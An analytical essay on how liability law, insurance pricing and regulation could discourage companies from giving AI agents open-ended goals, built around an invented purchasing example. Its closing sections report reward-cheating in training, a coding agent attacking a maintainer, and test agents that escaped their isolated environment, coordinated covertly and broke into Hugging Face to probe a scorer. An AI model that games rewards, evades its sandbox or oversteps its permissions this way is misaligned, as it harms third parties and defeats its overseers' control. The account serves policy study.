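All of this assumes that an AI agent is a product, which Ramakrishnan describes as unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the defendants' chatbot app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A claim that an agent lacks a stopping point would be about design. But this was a trial court's decision at an early stage of the case, and other courts don't have to follow it.

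Courts have disagreed about whether ordinary software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as one. In California in 2023, a federal judge accepted that certain features of social media platforms were products, but a state judge held that the platforms were not. The state judge still let negligence claims continue.

Congress could settle the question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so it might help a supplier that lost only money. It would treat deployers like developers mainly when they substantially modify a system or deliberately misuse it. A manufacturer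 that only gives a system a broad instruction is probably doing neither, so the bill would affect the choice of goal mostly by changing what developers build.

Even a clear rule that AI systems are products would leave out agents that nobody sells. If the manufacturer built the supplier-cost agent itself and used it only in its own business, the injured driver would have no product liability claim against it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that keeps a model private but uses it as a salesperson on public message boards, where it encourages a man's delusions until he attacks his brother. The brother could sue for negligence but not for a defective product. Ramakrishnan also lists other gaps, such as a model that thieves steal from a developer's computers.

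If product liability made developers build stopping points into the agents they sell, a large company that wanted an open-ended agent could build its own and avoid that liability altogether.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and liability under it doesn't depend on fault. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

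Under the Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The test doesn't depend on what the buyer expected, so it suits an injured bystander better than the American consumer expectations test. The claimant also doesn't have to identify an alternative design. But the Directive provides that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the driver couldn't win just by pointing to a rival's bounded agent.

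One of the Directive's recitals, the introductory passages that courts use to interpret it, states that a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. The developer of an agent that chooses its own steps would therefore struggle to argue that it wasn't responsible because nobody told the agent to shorten the unloading slots. This may be the strongest statutory support for holding developers financially responsible for open-endedness. But a recital doesn't create liability by itself. The Directive also keeps a defence, which member states can remove, for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It isn't clear how the recital and this defence fit together when nobody could have predicted the behaviour.

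The Directive makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the claimant can also obtain a presumption by showing that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. An agent that cuts costs as instructed hasn't obviously malfunctioned, so the driver would have to rely mainly on disclosure and the rule about complexity.

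Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so a supplier that is a company can't. An individual can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for purely financial loss, property used exclusively for work, or data used for professional purposes. The injured driver could therefore claim, but a self-employed supplier whose only loss was a contract could not.

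Unlike American law, the Directive treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so building the agent in-house wouldn't protect the company from the driver's claim. A company that buys an agent and gives it an open-ended goal doesn't become a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the agent, and writing an instruction that the agent was built to accept probably isn't a modification.

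## The case for insurance: charging more to cover open-ended agents

A manufacturer that builds its own agent to manage supplier costs may avoid product liability, but a supplier could still sue it for negligence, and the manufacturer would probably want insurance against that. No one yet knows whether a court would find it careless to give the agent an open-ended goal. An insurer has to estimate that risk to price a policy, and it can also attach conditions. Supporters of insurance think the price and conditions could influence the instructions managers write now, well before any lawsuit.

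### Why an insurer would charge the two agents differently

Trout and colleagues argue that liability gives companies only a vague incentive after the event, and that insurers turn it into definite rules, advice and discounts beforehand. Insurers can also reject reckless applicants, which matters because companies often need insurance to do business. By some estimates, more than 500 British firms already test or audit AI systems, but they lose little if a system they approved goes wrong, whereas an insurer has to pay the claim.

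The people making this argument often work in the insurance industry. They know the trade, but their stake in it gives them reason to be optimistic about what insurance can do. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, and the co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and the brokers Aon and Tysers. Weil and colleagues also want premiums tied to safety standards and certification, and three of the seven work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or for Aioi R&D Lab.

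Competition gives insurers a reason to charge more for open-ended agents, even if they don't care about safety. Suppose half of an insurer's customers run bounded agents that justify a premium of $12,000 a year, and half run open-ended agents that justify $22,500 (figures from an invented case worked out below). If the insurer charges everybody the average, $17,250, the customers with bounded agents overpay by $5,250, and a rival can win them by offering $12,000. The first insurer is left with customers who each pay $5,250 too little. This is *adverse selection*, and Trout and colleagues think the risk is high for AI agents because companies know much more about their agents than insurers do. An insurer can protect itself by finding out which agents are more dangerous and charging more for them.

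An open-ended agent might also cost more to insure than a bounded agent with the same expected loss, because insurers need more capital in reserve when losses vary more. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $10,000 a year for both, but the insurer must be ready to pay a hundred times as much for the second. Agents that choose their own steps seem more likely to cause rare, very large losses, because nobody has decided in advance what they will do. Trout and colleagues come close to making this point when they contrast ordinary business software, which has a bounded scope, with agents that receive "extremely open-ended prompts".

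*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a reason to expect insurance for open-ended agents to become more valuable. In its model, AI makes work ever cheaper, but people have limited time to check it. When agents act with broad agency instead of narrow instructions, checking their work and accepting liability for it become scarce services. Companies then profit from deploying unchecked agents, while other people bear much of the risk. The model sorts tasks by how much they cost to check, not by whether they have an end, but the two are related. For example, it is much harder to check that an agent wronged no supplier in a year of bargaining than to check that it matched 400 invoices.

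### What the underwriter would ask

Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask six main questions about an agent. The table shows how the manufacturer might answer them if its invoice agent only flags overcharges and its supplier-cost agent negotiates and signs contracts.

| Question | Invoice agent | Supplier-cost agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does it face outsiders or work internally? | Works internally | Deals with suppliers |
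| How autonomous is it? Does it recommend actions or execute them, and how much do people oversee it? | Recommends; an accountant decides | Executes; nobody approves its offers |
| Does it work alone or as part of a group of agents? | Alone | With separate agents for research and bargaining |
| What does it work with (text, code, voice, images, tools)? | Text | Text, email and contract software |
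| How open-ended is the use case? | One list of 400 invoices | Anything that lowers costs |
| How much does it transform what it receives? | Little | A great deal |

All the answers for the supplier-cost agent suggest a higher premium, but several depend on its permissions. If the invoice agent could pay bills by itself and the supplier-cost agent could only make suggestions, the underwriter might reasonably charge more for the invoice agent, despite its narrower use case. How much a bounded goal lowers the premium therefore depends on how much weight the question about use case gets, and Trout and colleagues don't assign weights.

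They expect some of the most useful information to be about people. An underwriter should ask who manages AI risk, what powers and track record they have, and whether they can explain basic safeguards such as the "rule of two". The underwriter should also look at what went wrong in tests and in use, and ideally at how often staff override the agent. The override rate could help show whether a purchasing manager who approves every contract is reading them.

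### The pricing formula

The answers feed into a formula for the premium:

*Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

- *Severity* is the cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate it from past incidents, including similar mistakes by human employees, and from *red teaming*, in which testers attack an agent to find out how much damage it could do.
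- *Probability* is the chance of an incident per unit of use. Because there have been few claims, Trout and colleagues would run the agent through realistic versions of its job and count the failures.
- *Exposure* is how much the company uses the agent. Insurers usually estimate this from revenue or headcount, but a direct measure, such as the number of requests the agent sends to its underlying model, would be more accurate.
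- The *system factor* raises or lowers the premium for features of the agent, such as those in the table, and for its safeguards. It can include features that clearly matter even if nobody can say exactly how much.
- The *sector factor* reflects where the agent works. The same agent is riskier in financial services than in managing a shop's stock.
- The *accumulation loading* is an extra charge for accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. A fault in a widely used model could do this.
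- Dividing by *1 − profit margin* makes the insurer's margin a fixed share of the premium.

The formula is schematic and has no numbers, so the ones here are invented. An incident costs $50,000 on average, one task in 100,000 leads to an incident, and the agent does 20,000 tasks a year. The base expected loss is therefore $10,000 a year. The insurer uses a system factor of 0.8 for the bounded agent and 1.5 for the open-ended one. For both agents, the sector factor is 1, the accumulation loading is 1.2 and the profit margin is 20%.

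*Bounded agent: $10,000 × 0.8 × 1 × 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = $12,000*

*Open-ended agent: $10,000 × 1.5 × 1 × 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = $22,500*

The whole difference of $10,500 comes from the system factor, which relies heavily on the underwriter's judgement. Each 0.1 on that factor adds $1,500 to the premium. If the purchasing manager approved every contract and the underwriter therefore reduced the open-ended agent's factor from 1.5 to 0.9, its premium would fall to $13,500. The manufacturer could then keep the open-ended goal and pay only $1,500 a year more than it would to insure the bounded agent.

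The example assumes that both agents do the same number of tasks, but an agent with no stopping point may well do more. If the supplier-cost agent did 40,000 tasks a year, its premium would double to $45,000, even if the underwriter had never asked about its goal. The manufacturer would then pay for its activity level, which a negligence rule generally fails to make it do. Trout and colleagues compare measuring AI use to the way commercial motor insurers collect driving data with sensors. Red teaming might also show that the supplier-cost agent can do more expensive damage, which would raise its severity. The insurer would have to avoid charging twice for the same danger, once through the test results and again through the system factor.

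Severity in this formula means the cost to the insurer, so the premium for liability cover reflects only what the policyholder is likely to owe. If suppliers have no legal claim for purely financial loss, that loss adds nothing to the premium, however likely the agent is to cause it.

### Charging for autonomy and authority to act

Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, would make an agent's autonomy one of the main things that determine its premium. The proposal has five levels:

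1. Assistive systems, such as chatbots, only produce advice, text or code.
2. Tool-enabled copilots can look things up and prepare actions, but a person approves any important decision.
3. Autonomous digital agents make transactions, change files or contact outsiders by themselves.
4. Multi-agent systems divide a larger goal among several agents.
5. Cyber-physical agents control things such as robots, vehicles or industrial machinery.

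A chatbot's bad advice causes a loss only if somebody follows it, whereas an agent with access to a payment system can cause the loss directly. The premium should therefore depend heavily on what the agent is authorised to do. Zhu wants insurers to ask whether the agent can spend money, contact outsiders, change working software, approve or refuse important decisions, handle sensitive data or control machinery. Approval steps, restricted access and a way to undo the agent's actions would count in its favour.

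Premiums set this way would depend more directly on an agent's permissions and approval requirements than on its goals. As under liability rules graded by autonomy, the manufacturer might pay more for an invoice agent that pays bills by itself (level 3) than for a supplier-cost agent whose offers all need approval (level 2). Zhu gives the example of a heavily supervised internal research agent, which poses a very different risk from a customer-facing agent that makes lending decisions, even if both run on the same model. But the research agent could easily have the more open-ended goal.

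An agent's goal could still affect the price through another part of the proposal. Because insurers have so few past claims to go on, Zhu wants them to build a library of scenarios in which agents cause losses and use it to set prices. An underwriter could list most of the ways reconciling 400 invoices might go wrong, but the list for "reduce our supplier costs" has no obvious end, and a cautious insurer would charge extra to cover the scenarios it hadn't thought of. Zhu doesn't draw this conclusion, but it may be the best reason for an insurer to charge more for an open-ended goal even when the agent's permissions are narrow.

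### Certification under AIUC-1

Examining every agent from scratch would be expensive, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely partly on certification. They compare four published standards and frameworks, including AIUC-1, which AIUC maintains. They disclose this conflict of interest and say that the co-authors from outside AIUC take no position on AIUC-1's relative merits.

AIUC-1 dates from 2025 and covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents in businesses. AIUC revises it every quarter. To be certified, an agent must reach set scores in standardised tests, which testers repeat each quarter. The other three require or recommend testing but set no pass mark. AIUC-1 is also unusually specific. For example, its requirement D001 prescribes safeguards against *hallucinations*, false statements that an AI system presents as fact. One such safeguard is citations that users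 can check. ISO 42001, a broader international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations.

D001 concerns the accuracy of an agent's output, so it limits neither the agent's permissions nor its goal. Trout and colleagues also say that an audit against a comprehensive standard for agents should check, among other things, limits on the tools an agent can use, which restrict its permissions, and procedures for referring decisions to a person, which are a form of approval. They expect underwriters to need a minimum standard for giving agents access only to the tools and data those agents require. Neither these proposals nor their account of AIUC-1 includes a requirement that an agent's goal have a defined scope or a stopping point.

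The manufacturer's supplier-cost agent could therefore hold the same certificate as its invoice agent. Trout and colleagues accept that a certificate isn't enough to set a price, because a certified agent that trades shares is a very different risk from one that summarises documents for a law firm. If open-ended goals led to expensive claims, AIUC could add a requirement about such goals at its next quarterly revision.

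### Monitoring how the agent is used

A certificate may also go out of date quickly. The manufacturer could have its agent certified while it reconciles invoices, then a month later tell it to cut supplier costs. Zhu warns that companies may change how they deploy or monitor their agents once they are insured.

Trout and colleagues propose to deal with this in two stages. At first, auditors would check all of a company's controls every year and test its agents about every quarter. A company that failed a check or test would get time and help to fix the problem. If it didn't fix it, the insurer could raise its premium or refuse to renew the policy. This would take a lot of work, but insurers would learn which controls reduce losses.

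Later, insurers would get most of their information from the companies that supply AI models and cloud computing, which already hold much of it. Insurers would see which tools an agent calls, how often and in what order, and how frequently it takes consequential actions such as moving money, running code or changing an outside system. The records would also show whether the agent stops for human approval when it should. The suppliers would also provide anonymised summaries of the agent's output, to show whether its use was "staying tightly scoped or expanding into new domains". The paper's example is an agent that was handling basic customer support and begins to give more financial advice.

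This part of the plan would do the most to keep a bounded agent bounded. If the manufacturer insured an invoice agent and the data showed it emailing suppliers about prices, the insurer could ask what had changed and charge more. A manager who wanted to expand the agent's task would have to consider the premium first.

But the data would show the range of an agent's tasks, not whether its goal has an end. If the manufacturer had insured its agent as a supplier-cost agent, the agent might send a similar mix of emails and offers all year, and the insurer would see no expansion. Trout and colleagues say model suppliers might also share the structure of *system prompts*, an agent's standing instructions. Those instructions could reveal whether the agent has a stopping point, but the plan doesn't call for anyone to look for one.

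### Precedents from electricity, fire and nuclear power

Much of the case rests on what insurers have done before. In 1894, property insurers who were worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify equipment. No law required certification at first, but insurers and retailers came to expect it, and electrical codes later required it. For example, the organisation introduced a standard in 1996 for arc-fault circuit interrupters, which cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking. The American electrical code required them from 1999. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements may have contributed.

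Fire insurers also grade whole communities. The Insurance Services Office, an American advisory body, scores each one from 0 to 105.5 on its fire service, emergency communications and water supply, and property insurers charge less where the score is high. Trout and colleagues imagine a similar score for AI agents. They list the agents' safeguards, monitoring and test results as factors, along with how well the company manages them, but not the agent's goal.

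Nuclear power provides the best evidence that insurers can price a new technology before it has caused many losses. Insurers estimated that there would be about one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, and a later study found that this was roughly right. A government report from the same period had estimated one for every 20,000 years. But there were few nuclear plants, and insurers could afford to send engineers to inspect them. They are unlikely to inspect a small business's AI purchasing agent as closely.

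Nuclear insurers have also varied premiums by up to about 40% according to engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security, such as reliable backups. In the invented example, the bounded agent's premium was 47% lower than the open-ended agent's, a bigger difference than either of these. The discounts reward safeguards, which an open-ended agent can have too. A 40% discount would reduce the open-ended agent's premium from $22,500 to $13,500, saving the manufacturer $9,000, compared with the $10,500 it could save by switching to the bounded agent.

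The other precedents mostly reward care as well. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25% for American anaesthetists who adopted safer practices, developed partly from insurers' claims data. The discounts did not depend on giving less anaesthesia. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Similarly, Underwriters Laboratories made electrical equipment safer without asking people to use less electricity. If AI insurance follows this pattern, it will produce open-ended agents with better safeguards.

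That would suit Trout and colleagues, whose stated aim is to help companies adopt AI agents. They cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. A manufacturer that has limited its agent to invoices because it fears a ruinous claim might give it the open-ended goal once it can buy insurance for $22,500 a year.

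## The case for rules set in advance

Liability and insurance can make it more expensive for a company to give its agent certain goals, but they don't forbid any. If the manufacturer is willing to pay the higher premium, it can still tell its agent to "reduce our supplier costs". A legislature could instead ban some agents, license them, or make companies test them and report the results before anybody gets hurt. Supporters of such rules generally want to keep liability as well, but they don't think it is enough on its own.

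### Four tests for choosing between liability and regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine which method controls a danger better:

- whether companies or a public authority know more about the risk
- whether companies could pay for all the harm they might do
- whether they might escape a lawsuit over it
- how much each method costs to run

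In terms of knowledge, liability seems better suited than rules set in advance to governing a deployer's choice of goal. The manufacturer knows what its agent is for, how much a broad goal saves and which suppliers might suffer, whereas an authority would have to learn this about thousands of companies. But the authority might know more about the underlying model. If the model occasionally lies in negotiations, one manufacturer may see this happen once and dismiss it, while an authority that collects reports from many companies could notice a pattern.

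Regulation works better than liability where companies can't pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to face a claim. An agent could do more damage than its owner can afford to pay for, and a supplier may never discover that an agent wronged it. In the invented example used so far, the manufacturer went back to the open-ended goal once it expected to pay for less than half of the harm. A rule set in advance applies even if no victim comes forward.

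Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts do nothing until somebody sues. An authority has to inspect companies whose agents never harm anyone.

Shavell concluded that liability should mainly control the kinds of accident that typically lead to tort claims, while regulation should directly constrain activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. On this view, liability seems to suit an agent that bargains with suppliers, and regulation one that runs a chemical plant. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither method alone reduces risk by the right amount and that using both is generally better. Regulators know too little to set the right rule for each company, and companies discount damages they may never have to pay.

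### Test results that become evidence

Shavell's comparison gives companies credit for knowing their own risks. Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives them a reason not to find out.

A company that tests its product and finds a danger can point to the test as proof of care. But a claimant's lawyer can use the results to show that the product caused the injury and that the company knew it might. Proof that the company knew can add punitive damages to the compensation. Companies are already reluctant to test because bad results can hurt sales, and the prospect of lawsuits makes them more reluctant. Ramakrishnan says lawyers will recognise this problem from cases about toxic substances. But makers of chemicals, cars and household goods also answer to federal regulators that can require them to test and report. He thinks the problem is worse in AI, which has had no comparable regulator and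 where most of the expertise needed to discover the risks is inside the companies.

Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Victims would no longer need the test results to prove carelessness, but could still use them to help prove causation and win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anybody download its newest model. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model it was. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers, it could have logged the use. Liability therefore gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, the chance that a court would find this choice careless at least discourages it, but carelessness is irrelevant under strict liability.

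Ramakrishnan writes about developers, but a deployer faces a similar decision. Suppose the manufacturer could spend $5,000 on simulated negotiations to see what its agent does when told to cut supplier costs. In the earlier example, the open-ended goal is worth $180,000 a year and the fixed task $160,000, and a manufacturer that carelessly keeps the open-ended goal owes an average of $40,000 in damages. If the test shows that the agent lies to suppliers, the manufacturer does best by switching to the fixed task, which leaves it with $155,000 after the cost of the test. If it never runs the test, and a court accepts that it couldn't have known about the lying, it keeps the full $180,000.

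The court might not accept that, since negligence covers what a company should have known as well as what it did know. If judges consider it careless to skip a cheap test, the manufacturer that didn't test nets only $140,000, and testing becomes the better choice even when the manufacturer expects a bad result. But a supplier could argue this much more easily if the manufacturer had skipped a recognised test, which a rule set in advance could provide.

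The manufacturer will do some testing of its agent anyway, mainly to see whether it saves money. It has less reason to check whether the agent deceives anybody, or to keep full records of what the agent tells suppliers. This weakens the whole case for using liability to encourage bounded goals. Courts and insurers can make open-ended agents more expensive only if somebody finds out how much more harm they do, and the companies best placed to find out would be gathering evidence against themselves.

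Ramakrishnan considers several laws that would penalise developers for failing to investigate risks. A developer that had wrongfully harmed somebody could owe extra damages if it hadn't looked for and disclosed the harm, or if it hadn't hired independent experts to investigate such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not hiring such experts. He also suggests penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer uses. These last penalties could favour bounded agents, because if one leading developer made its agents require a stopping point, its rivals would be taking a legal risk by not doing the same.

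He doubts that such changes would be enough, because any liability gives companies some reason to avoid learning about risks. He therefore wants developers to have a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks, and independent parties to have the power to check that they do. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. He has changed his mind because he now thinks they are emerging.

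### Banning or licensing some designs

A duty to investigate would still let companies choose open-ended goals. Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that some agents shouldn't exist at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade agents by how much of the program the model controls:

| Type of agent | What the model decides |
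|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to put into it |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. A chatbot's mistake may end with a wrong answer, but a multi-step agent can go on to make further mistakes based on the first. An attacker who hijacks an agent can extract confidential information, then use it to damage the victim's finances or find more targets. They accept that more autonomous agents can also be more helpful, but think semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

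A legislature that banned fully autonomous agents on this definition would miss many open-ended ones. The manufacturer's supplier-cost agent could look for savings indefinitely using only the email and contract software it came with, so it would count as a multi-step agent. An invoice agent that wrote a short program to compare 400 invoices would come closer to the ban but would probably still be allowed. Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", and the developer could confine the program to an isolated part of the computer, which would limit the agent's permissions but not its goal.

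Their description of a multi-step agent suggests a more direct rule. In such an agent, the model determines whether the agent continues. A law could require ordinary program code to control this instead, for example by stopping the agent after the 400th invoice or a set number of steps. Every agent would then have a stopping point, although a manager could restart the supplier-cost agent each morning.

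A ban on open-ended goals would also treat very different companies alike. In the earlier example with ten customers, a ban would cost more than the harm it prevented, because the three companies that search for new materials gain so much from an open-ended goal. But liability alone might not deter any of the ten. Each open-ended goal causes an extra $40,000 of harm a year. If the companies expected to pay for only 40% of this, the goal would cost each of them $16,000 a year, which is less than the $20,000 that even the seven ordinary companies gain from it.

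Adding a licence fee of 5 would bring the cost to 21. The ordinary companies would then switch to a fixed task, and the materials companies would pay the fee and carry on. The authority wouldn't have to know which companies were which, though it would still have to decide which goals needed a licence.

### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, but their main requirements don't limit an agent's goal or autonomy. Britain has an authorisation process that comes closer, but it applies only to self-driving vehicles.

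California's SB 53 makes major AI companies publish their safety protocols and protects employees who raise concerns (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are much the same. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 1, 2027, so in late 2026 only California's is in force.

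Illinois demands the most. Developers must review their safety frameworks every year and publish a report on their assessments of catastrophic risk by the time they deploy a new frontier model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028 at the earliest, large developers must also hire an independent auditor each year to check their internal controls and their compliance with the Act. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty for a first violation as $1 million, less than 0.2% of a large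 developer's annual revenue.

California added two more laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

The audits and incident reports should reduce the disclosure problem, since a large developer in Illinois will break the law if it keeps quiet about a serious incident. But they do little to favour bounded agents. An auditor might check a developer's promise to limit its agents' goals, but only if the developer has chosen to make one. And a manufacturer that buys an agent and tells it to cut costs has no duties under the three frontier laws, because it hasn't trained a frontier model.

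These laws take some account of autonomy when they define the risks a developer must address. Ramakrishnan quotes California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An agent that obtained a discount by fraud might fit that description, but the laws are about much larger harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at more than 50 people. The wording may also encourage developers to have people approve an agent's actions, because meaningful oversight takes the agent's conduct outside this part of the definition and adding a stopping point wouldn't.

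### The defence of liability

Defenders of liability reply that an authority can't know enough about each company to choose its agent's goal, and that finding out would be expensive. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) argues that negligence is inherently cheaper to enforce because courts examine a company's behaviour only after harm occurs. Suppose 10,000 manufacturers run purchasing agents, half with open-ended goals and half with fixed tasks, and the yearly chances of harm are 3% and 1%, as before. Courts would have at most 200 cases a year to examine, and 150 of them would involve open-ended goals. An authority would have 10,000 agents to inspect. It could inspect a sample instead, but most of the companies it visited would have agents that had harmed nobody.

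Shavell adds that courts should therefore examine behaviour in more detail than regulators do, and that in practice they do. A supplier's lawyer might read months of emails to find out why a manager chose such a broad instruction. An inspector with thousands of agents to check would probably work from a list of things that are easy to verify, such as which accounts each agent can use.

Rules can also go out of date quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A threshold that legislators set to cover a few exceptional models may soon cover many ordinary ones. The scale that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in February 2025 has a similar weakness. It puts agents that write and run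 new code at the top, but companies now use such agents for routine programming. A negligence standard can change with the technology, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have done at the time.

Liability also has the advantage of already existing. Ramakrishnan himself points out that tort law governs a new technology automatically, before any legislature has acted. A supplier that an agent defrauds can sue now, though it may well lose. The Illinois Act became law in July 2026, but it doesn't require any audits before 2028.

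A manager choosing an agent's goal this year can't know what a court will later consider reasonable. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that when courts make mistakes, unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from doing useful things. They suggest that where an activity is worth more to society than to the company, it can make sense to set safety standards in advance and let compliance reduce, or in some cases remove, the company's liability.

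A legislature could use this idea to favour bounded agents directly, by providing that a deployer that chooses a bounded goal for its agent has taken reasonable care in that choice. The manufacturer could then run its invoice agent without worrying that a court would find the task too broad, though a plaintiff could still challenge its choice of the supplier-cost goal. The manufacturer could still be liable if it gave the invoice agent careless permissions, such as the power to pay any bill that arrived by email.

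## Whether courts can see an agent's goals or only its permissions and outcomes

A safe harbour for bounded goals helps a deployer only if the deployer can show a court, perhaps years later, what goal its agent had. A supplier that accuses the deployer of choosing too broad a goal must also show what the goal was. Suppose the manufacturer's supplier-cost agent emailed a supplier forged quotes from competing suppliers. The supplier might try to prove that the manager's instruction contained no limits, that the agent had the power to send such emails and sent them, or that the underlying model had learned in training to deceive people.

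### The written instruction

The manager's instruction is text, and so are the standing instructions and settings around it. The deployer normally has copies, and the developer may have them too if the agent runs on its servers. In an American lawsuit, the supplier can demand them through *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side has to hand over relevant documents. The supplier can also subpoena a developer it hasn't sued.

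These documents are good evidence of what the manager asked for. An article in the National Law Review warns companies that they will have to explain how their decisions gave a system "its objective, its access, and its room to act". But the manager's instruction may not describe what the agent was doing when it caused the harm. An agent that runs for weeks receives further messages from people, software and other agents, and breaks a broad instruction into smaller goals that nobody wrote.

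### The log of permissions and actions

A log records the agent's messages, the tools it used and the approvals it received. The account settings record the agent's permissions. Deployers, developers and suppliers of connected software may each hold part of this record, and a claimant can obtain it in the same ways as the instruction.

The evidence may be hard to assemble. *Acting with AI* discusses a coding agent that reportedly published an article attacking a software maintainer after he rejected its work. In that case, the evidence would include configuration files, scheduled tasks, online comments, drafts and publication times.

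Actions are still easier to prove than goals, because a court can often check the agent's log against other parties' records. The supplier has its own copy of the forged quote, and a bank has a record of each payment.

The main weakness of relying on logs is that the company being sued often controls them and may prefer not to keep evidence against itself. *Acting with AI* proposes requiring the company that controls the logging to keep records that reveal any tampering. If entries were missing or selective, a court could assume that the omitted entries would have hurt that company's case, or make the company disprove the claim against it.

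### What the model learned in training

Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. A model that earns rewards by cheating may learn to cheat, even though nobody told it to. The evidence that it has learned this consists of the training tasks, the rewards, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and the model itself. The developer holds nearly all of this evidence and would probably resist a subpoena by claiming trade secrets.

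An expert could run the model through simulated negotiations and count how often it lied. But the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model since the harm, and the result could depend heavily on the instructions and tools the expert gave the model.

The expert could also examine the model's internal workings, though *Acting with AI* considers this a dead end for courts. Researchers still can't interpret neural networks well enough for a trial to rely on the results. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, is easier to read. An incident in July 2026 shows how far it can serve as evidence of an agent's goals.

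### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It gave each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent had to use to retrieve a piece of data. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the company switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet.

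In the test described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many tasks were impossible because the intended weakness didn't work. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another and also reached the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of its working systems and copied private code.

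METR, a research organisation that studied about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices, concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly out of interest in how the test's automated scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test, but they had already worked out the data they needed to submit. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anybody.

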